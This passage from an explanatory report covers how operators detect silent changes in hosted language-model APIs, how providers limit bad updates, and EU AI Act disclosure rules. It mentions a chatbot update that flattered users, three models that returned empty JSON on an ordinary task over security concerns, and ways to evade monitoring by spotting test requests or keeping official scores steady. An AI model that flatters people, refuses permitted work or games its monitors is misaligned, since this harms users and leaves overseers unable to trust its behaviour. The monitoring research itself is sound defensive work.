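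Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with open weights. A host can quantize such a model or replace the software that runs it, so the same model can differ between hosts even though anyone can download the weights. The high share of open models is less striking given that about four fifths of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host them.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the companies in June and July 2025 about earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. No company confirmed a specific change.

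Some of the real changes were probably harmless. On one model hosted by Chutes, the text of the leading tokens changed but their probabilities did not. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in the code that converts tokens to text. The method cannot distinguish such a change from the arrival of a worse model, because S measures only how far the probabilities have moved.

The method also needs log probabilities, which most services don't return. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, and only 164 (23%) returned them. Access can also become more expensive. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, though not through its own API, so the cheapest form of the test no longer worked on OpenRouter. A provider could also hide a change by recognising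 the monitoring requests and answering them from the old model, though this could hurt its reputation if anyone found out.

### Detection without probabilities

Two months after the first paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) described B3IT, a method that needs only the text of the replies. It relies on prompts for which the model's two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied.

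Even at temperature zero, rounding differences can decide between two equally likely tokens, so the same prompt can get "Yes" on one request and "Sorry" on the next. If the provider then changes the weights even slightly, one token will probably become more likely than the other, and the service will give the same answer every time. An operator can detect the change when the answers stop varying.

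The mathematics shows why a tie is so sensitive. Before it produces probabilities, a model gives each token a score. If "Yes" leads "Sorry" by d and no other token is in contention, then at temperature T

P("Yes") = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

In a tie d is zero, so each word has a 50% chance at any temperature. Suppose an update moves d to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, "Yes" rises only to 51.2%, a change that would take thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3%. But if "Yes" had started with a lead of 2, the service would have answered "Yes" every time at this temperature, before and after the update. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit if the leading tokens are tied and vanishes if they are not.

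Exact ties between tokens turn up often because models calculate with few digits and busy servers add noise; otherwise they would be extremely rare. To find them, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. If two tokens are equally likely, both will appear in three attempts 75% of the time. The tester then sends each of the kept prompts 50 times to record how often each answer comes up, and repeats a few of them at every later check. The prompts rarely work on another model, so the tester has to find new ones for each model.

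Testing a single prompt with three replies would cause many false alarms. If two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model will give three identical replies a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, the chance that all five do this is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000. In their experiments, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used five prompts with three replies each, and averaged how far the new answers were from the recorded ones.

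In tests on altered versions of nine open models with up to 9 billion weights, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that would cost about $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method, a version of model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Log-probability tracking did slightly better than B3IT, as expected, since it uses more information.

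The researchers looked for suitable prompts on 131 endpoints and found at least one on 102 (78%). That figure may not hold for the best models, because they excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. Models that reason at length before they answer are also more expensive to test, and the method did not work on two endpoints that hid the reasoning completely.

B3IT is also becoming harder to use, because it needs a temperature at or near zero, which operators can no longer set on the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. At a normal temperature, a tie is much less sensitive to model changes, as the example shows.

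Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues took 53 endpoints from an earlier set, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and monitored them once a day for 23 days. They found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them, whereas the earlier study had no such confirmation. According to the changelog, on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights. The method detected this change without using the changelog. Two more changes, in a DeepSeek model on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may also have been model replacements, but the only evidence is a similar switch at Together AI.

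### What an operator's own tests add

The kettle shop needs its own test cases to check whether its assistant still handles refunds correctly, because none of these methods can measure that. The test cases could be 200 past conversations, each with a note of what a good reply must contain.

Such tests measure what the operator cares about, but they can miss a change completely. As Gao and colleagues point out, a test that records only passes and failures does not register any other difference between two replies. If the assistant becomes colder, or starts to praise customers for their complaints, it may still handle every refund correctly.

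An overall score can also hide changes in individual answers, as it did on the medical exam in 2023. To avoid this in the algebra test, Chauvin and colleagues compared the two models' accuracy on each question and then averaged the differences.

Cost limits how often an operator can run its own tests. If each of the shop's 200 cases uses 500 tokens of input and 200 of output, one run costs 78 cents at the prices Chauvin and colleagues used. Daily runs would cost about $285 a year and hourly runs about $6,800, compared with 14 cents for tracking log probabilities. DailyBench, a public project that tested five models four times a day, spent $5 a day and stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

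Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method as a cheap first check that leads to a fuller investigation. The shop would track probabilities every hour and run the 200 cases whenever the probabilities shift. It would still need to run the cases on a regular schedule, because some harmful changes would not shift the probabilities. For example, a new filter for questions about attack software, like the one Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5, would still let the letter "x" through.

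Anthropic's serving faults of 2025 would also have been hard to catch this way. The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A tester who sent one request an hour would have had an 82% chance of missing it for a whole day, and one odd reading among 24 would hardly have moved the average. The compiler fault affected the step that picks a token based on the probabilities. If a service calculates the log probabilities it reports before that step, they could look normal even when the customer gets the wrong token. B3IT checks the output tokens, so it would have had a better chance of catching the compiler fault, provided the fault affected the few prompts in the test.

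People who use a model through a chatbot have even fewer options. In April 2025, the ChatGPT app did not show log probabilities or let users set the temperature, so they could have measured that month's update only by typing the same questions many times before and after it.

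## How can the reach of a bad update be limited?

People have already received a change by the time anyone measures it. A provider can limit how many people a bad update reaches by catching the fault before release, starting with few users, or withdrawing the update quickly. An operator has no say in the provider's releases, but it can limit the damage a bad reply does.

### Tests before release

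A provider's pre-release tests catch only the faults someone thought to look for. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so the update's good scores did not measure it.

Test results also have to affect the decision to release an update. OpenAI was already evaluating hallucination and deception at the time, but used the results more to track its overall progress than to block a launch. It reserved red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, for frontier models and risky new products. An incremental update to an existing chatbot could easily fall outside both categories.

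Faults in serving code need different tests, because the weights may be fine. After Thai and Chinese characters turned up in English answers, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working set-ups from broken ones. The character check would probably catch the same fault again, but it wouldn't detect a router that sends requests to the wrong servers, because the resulting answers look normal even though they are worse.

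### Canary releases and rare behaviour

In a canary release, the provider applies a change to a small share of traffic and watches for problems before releasing it to everyone. This works well for catching crashes, garbled text or a sudden jump in refusals. But Anthropic's canary groups did not catch its three serving faults of 2025. One of them, the routing fault, affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for its first 24 days, and Anthropic did not identify it in that time. A provider might well choose a share of that size for a canary release.

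Rare behaviour is especially hard to catch this way. Suppose the current version of a model gives a harmful reply in 1 conversation out of 10,000, and a new version does so in 3 out of 10,000. The provider tries the new version on 10,000 conversations. It should expect three harmful replies, or one if the new version is really no worse than the old, but the actual number depends on chance. If the expected number is m, and the harmful replies occur independently, the chance of exactly k of them is close to

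e^(−m) × m^k / k!

| Harmful replies in the canary | Chance if the rate is still 1 in 10,000 | Chance if it is now 3 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 15% |
| 2 | 18% | 22% |
| 3 | 6% | 22% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 35% |

If the provider stops the release after three harmful replies, it catches the worse version 58% of the time and stops a harmless one 8% of the time. Waiting for a fourth cuts false alarms to 2%, but the provider then catches the worse version only about a third of the time.

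A larger canary solves this. If the provider knows the old rate precisely, 60,000 conversations are enough, with 6 harmful replies expected at the old rate and 18 at the new one. Stopping the release at 13 harmful replies would catch the worse version 91% of the time and wrongly stop just under 1% of harmless releases.

More often the provider has to measure both versions at once, partly because the questions people ask change from week to week. A standard formula gives the number of conversations needed in each of two equal groups:

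n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harmful replies. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.0003, n is 78,400. The provider therefore needs about 80,000 conversations in each group, and would expect roughly 8 harmful replies in one and 24 in the other.

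That is very little traffic for the largest providers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If 1% of them each had one conversation a week with the new version, the provider would collect 80,000 conversations in less than three hours on average. The kettle shop, with perhaps 200 conversations a day, would need 400 days to fill one group.

Counting the harmful replies is harder than collecting the conversations. People can't read 160,000 conversations in an afternoon, so a classifier has to do the counting, and classifiers make mistakes. If the classifier finds every harmful reply but also flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will flag about 11 conversations in 10,000 with the old version and 13 with the new one. By the same formula, each group then needs about 470,000 conversations, six times as many as before.

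A larger sample doesn't help if the provider measures the wrong thing. With ten times as many users, OpenAI's A/B test would only have measured more precisely how much people enjoyed the flattery. Short tests also easily miss harms that develop slowly. Someone who comes to depend on a chatbot over several months looks like a satisfied customer in a three-day test.

### Expansion, monitoring and rollback

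After a canary, a provider can release the update in steps, perhaps to 5% of users, then 25%, then everyone, pausing between steps. If OpenAI had held its April update at 5% over the first weekend, a twentieth as many people would have received it before the company recognised the problem. OpenAI would still have depended on users' complaints, but 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users was 25 million people, and they would probably have complained enough for the company to notice.

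After problems with its coding assistant in 2026, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for any change that might make the model less capable. During a soak period, a change stays at a limited stage of the rollout for a while before it goes further.

A drawback of partial releases is that users' complaints contradict one another, as they did when Anthropic's faults reached only some of its users. A provider that staggers its releases therefore needs to record which version answered each request.

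Monitoring after release finds obvious faults quickly. OpenAI recognised the flattery within two days, but Anthropic didn't start investigating its routing fault until about three weeks after it began, because the fault made answers worse without making them look odd.

A rollback shortens a fault that has already reached people. The provider needs an earlier version that is ready to run, and it must know which change to undo. OpenAI had both in April 2025, and its rollback still took about 24 hours. Anthropic took eight days to withdraw the change that had corrupted Sonnet 4's output, presumably because it first had to find the cause. With the compiler fault, it withdrew the new code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers had never reproduced the bug on that model. This is sensible when a change is easy to undo, because the provider doesn't have to spend time proving that the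 change is at fault. But if the shop's assistant has already wrongly promised fifty refunds, a rollback won't cancel those promises.

### What operators can do

Pinning a snapshot gives the operator time to run regression tests on the next snapshot, such as rerunning the shop's 200 past conversations. The operator then has to decide which results are bad enough to justify refusing an update.

Chishti and colleagues propose a framework for that decision. The operator writes a production contract, a list of what the application needs from the model, with thresholds that a program can check. The operator also groups test prompts by the kind of damage a failure would do and scores each group separately. A compatibility gate compares the scores with the contract and holds back any version that falls short until someone reviews it.

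Their example is an assistant that writes database software. Under its contract, the code must pass more than 95% of the tests in its group, plus some mandatory ones. Every JSON output must have the correct format, and no code may fail a security check. If a new version wrote better database code but misformatted one JSON output in ten, its average score might well go up. The gate would still block that version, because JSON formatting has its own threshold.

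Chishti and colleagues tried the testing part on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, using 25 prompts on login functions, data validation and structured output. Database and login code stayed consistent across the models, while JSON tasks varied more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the researchers wanted Python. On a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON, but three newer models returned empty JSON because of security concerns.

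This is weak support for the framework. The paper gives no pass rates for the groups and no overall score, so readers can't check whether the groups reveal anything an average would hide. The trial also never used a gate to block an update. It mostly compared models that an operator would choose by name, some from different size classes. It does suggest that output formats are more fragile than the code itself, which fits what happened to GPT-4's programs on LeetCode in 2023.

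Chishti and colleagues admit that they set their thresholds by intuition and don't know how many runs are enough. They ran each prompt at most five times. A model that breaks the JSON format in 5% of attempts has a 77% chance of completing five runs without an error, so it would usually appear to meet a requirement of 100%. An operator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A strict threshold can also reject a model that hasn't changed. If a model passes 96% of database tests in the long run and the gate requires more than 95% on a set of 100, the model will fail the gate 37% of the time.

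A gate can block only updates that the operator can refuse, which in practice means new snapshots. When the provider changes the serving code, tightens filters or replaces the weights behind an alias, the framework can only alert the operator, who can then rewrite its prompts, change its workflow or switch to a fallback, and test again.

The fallback might be a second provider. Suppose the shop permanently sends half of its customers to each of two providers. It may then receive twice as many bad updates, but each affects half as many customers. The expected damage stays about the same, but the shop is much less likely to fail every customer at once. It can also compare the two halves and move everyone to the better one when their results differ, but it has to maintain and test two sets of prompts. Buying the same model through another company's cloud gives weaker protection. It would have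 spared an operator nearly all of Anthropic's serving faults in 2025, but a fault in the model's weights would affect both services.

Some fallbacks need no model. The shop could keep an ordinary web form for refunds, with staff to read it, and send customers there when the assistant fails its tests. It could also write its £100 limit into its own software instead of the system prompt, so that the software blocks larger refunds whatever the model replies. A bad update could then lead to many undeserved £20 refunds, but no £500 ones. This protection works even against faults nobody has anticipated or noticed, provided they lead to an action the software can check. It doesn't prevent replies that are rude or that flatter a customer into a bad decision.

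### Fast repairs and slow releases

The main argument against slowing updates down is that updates fix faults as well as introduce them. If a provider releases every update in stages, some deployments keep a known fault for longer.

Suppose 1,000 deployments use one model. The provider can update all of them on the first day or 100 a day. The table counts deployment-days with a fault when the update introduces the fault and when it repairs one that every deployment already has. The provider takes three days to notice a new fault, and the update stays live for a fourth day while the provider rolls it back.

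| The update | All 1,000 on day one | 100 more each day |
|---|---|---|
| introduces a fault | 4,000 | 900 |
| repairs a fault | 0 | 4,500 |

Staggering prevents 3,100 deployment-days of exposure to faults when the update is bad, but adds 4,500 when the update is a repair. If all faults were equally serious, slow release would be worthwhile only if harmful updates were at least about one and a half times as common as repairs. Staggering would prevent less exposure if a fault took longer to notice because fewer people were affected. If it took six days, the 900 deployment-days of exposure under staggering would become 2,700.

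Real repairs can also be slow. Anthropic's routing fix of September 2025 took 12 days to reach all of its own platform and 14 days to reach all of Amazon's Bedrock. Delay is most dangerous when the fault is a security hole, because an attacker can look for deployments that the provider hasn't repaired yet.

Fast repair is also risky, because a repair can itself be a bad update. A rewrite meant to fix an earlier problem with numerical precision set off Anthropic's compiler fault in August 2025. A provider does better to match its speed to what it is releasing. It can roll back to the previous version quickly, because that version has already served all users. Newly written repairs need at least a brief canary release, and new weights should roll out most slowly, because they can change any answer on any subject.

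Repairs can be slowest among operators who run their own copies of a model, because each operator has to install the fix. If 5% of those still running a faulty copy installed it each month, more than half would still have the fault after a year.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes duties directly relevant to model updates. It uses the term "downstream provider" for a company that builds someone else's model into its own product, a category that includes many of the businesses this report calls operators.

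RGPD's *Article 53* reproduces the central rule, which requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including test results, for regulators who ask for it. The provider must also keep up-to-date information available to companies that intend to build on the model. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text from July 2026, summarises the duties in the same way. Neither duty sets a notice period, so a provider can keep its documents up to date without warning anyone before it changes a model.

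The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) is voluntary, and following it helps a provider demonstrate compliance with the AI Act but is not conclusive proof. Signatories update their documentation after "relevant changes", including new versions of the same model, and keep the old documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. Barring exceptional circumstances, they have 14 days to give downstream providers any further information they need to understand the model. OpenAI's April update lasted less than a week, so an answer sent on the 14th day would have arrived after it was withdrawn. The Code only encourages signatories to consider making the documentation public.

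The *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies this chapter marks some items that downstream providers should receive without having to ask. It includes evidence of the model's authenticity. According to Dastra's copy of the form, this can be a secure hash if the provider distributes the model's files, or the service's web address if the provider hosts the model. Unlike a hash, an address can stay the same when the model is updated, so it identifies the service but not the model's weights.

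Stricter rules apply to the most advanced models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces these rules, along with a statement from the chairs who led the drafting. The chairs assumed that the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. Each signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why its model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if that explanation has been "materially undermined", for example by further post-training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It normally sends the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. The public gets at most a summary, and the chapter does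 not require a separate notice to operators.

This is the closest that these texts come to stopping a bad update in advance, and it depends on the meaning of "materially". The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" and "confirmed" but not "material". OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, so if the Code had existed then, the company could have decided in good faith that no new assessment was necessary. Flattery might not have counted anyway, because the four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Public mental health appears only in a list of examples to consider when looking for further risks. Accidental faults in serving code fit the rule even less well, since nobody intends to change the model.

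The same chapter sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents based on the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. The period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved. The rule would therefore cover a silent update that led to a death, even if the provider had considered the change trivial.

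The term "substantial" causes similar difficulty. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the rules use it to decide when a modified model needs fresh scrutiny, but rarely tie it to any measure of behaviour. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* refers to Commission guidance from July 2025 on when a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. Abraham and Bucknall describe the threshold in the Commission's guidelines as an indicative amount of computation, suited mainly to fine-tuning. Rewriting a system prompt or adding a routing rule requires no training, so either change could alter every reply and stay far below such a threshold.

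### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace these words with three kinds of trigger, each of which would oblige the provider to do something specific.

A capability trigger applies when a model's scores on a set of benchmarks shift beyond a threshold, when its refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts change significantly, or when it gains a dangerous ability. The provider must then repeat the full safety evaluation. A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts differ from its earlier answers by more than a calibrated distance, for example because fewer of them keep to a required format. The provider then updates its documentation. A component trigger applies whenever the provider changes a system prompt, classifier, routing policy, tool or similar part, and requires no measurement of behaviour. The provider records the change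 and discloses it within a fixed period.

The 2023 changes to GPT-4 would probably have set off the first two triggers, since the model stopped answering most opinion questions and began to wrap its code in formatting marks. The flattery of April 2025 might have gone undetected unless the fixed prompts included people asking for advice on bad ideas. Anthropic's load-balancing change of 29 August 2025 arguably comes under the component trigger. If the disclosure period was short enough, operators could have compared a dated public entry with their own complaints that week. But a busy provider makes many such changes. OpenAI's engineers reviewed more than 100 code changes when they investigated Codex, and an operator given a list that long would still have to guess which entry mattered.

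Disclosure alone doesn't delay an update. Of the three triggers, only the capability trigger might, and only if regulators required the new evaluation before release. Abraham and Bucknall do not specify this. They call their numerical thresholds illustrative, but their descriptions of the triggers contain no numbers. They also leave open which behaviours should count and how to calibrate the drift measure, so a regulator who adopted the scheme would still have to define much of what counts as "material".

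They also acknowledge that providers could learn to keep their scores steady on the official prompts while behaviour changed elsewhere. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting trusted outsiders test with secret ones, would make this harder but not impossible. The scheme works less well for open models because other companies may alter them after release. Providers will probably resist the cost and the extra exposure to audits, though makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already follow formal rules for disclosing changes.

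Outsiders would need permission to check whether a provider had met its duties, and six of the nine providers in the survey have terms that might forbid such checks. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want a legal safe harbour for researchers who benchmark models in good faith, including researchers the provider did not choose. The conditions would include open methods, no commercial purpose and notice to the provider. The Code of Practice already contains a narrower protection. Its signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators they have given access to, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, one of which can delay publication by up to 30 business days.
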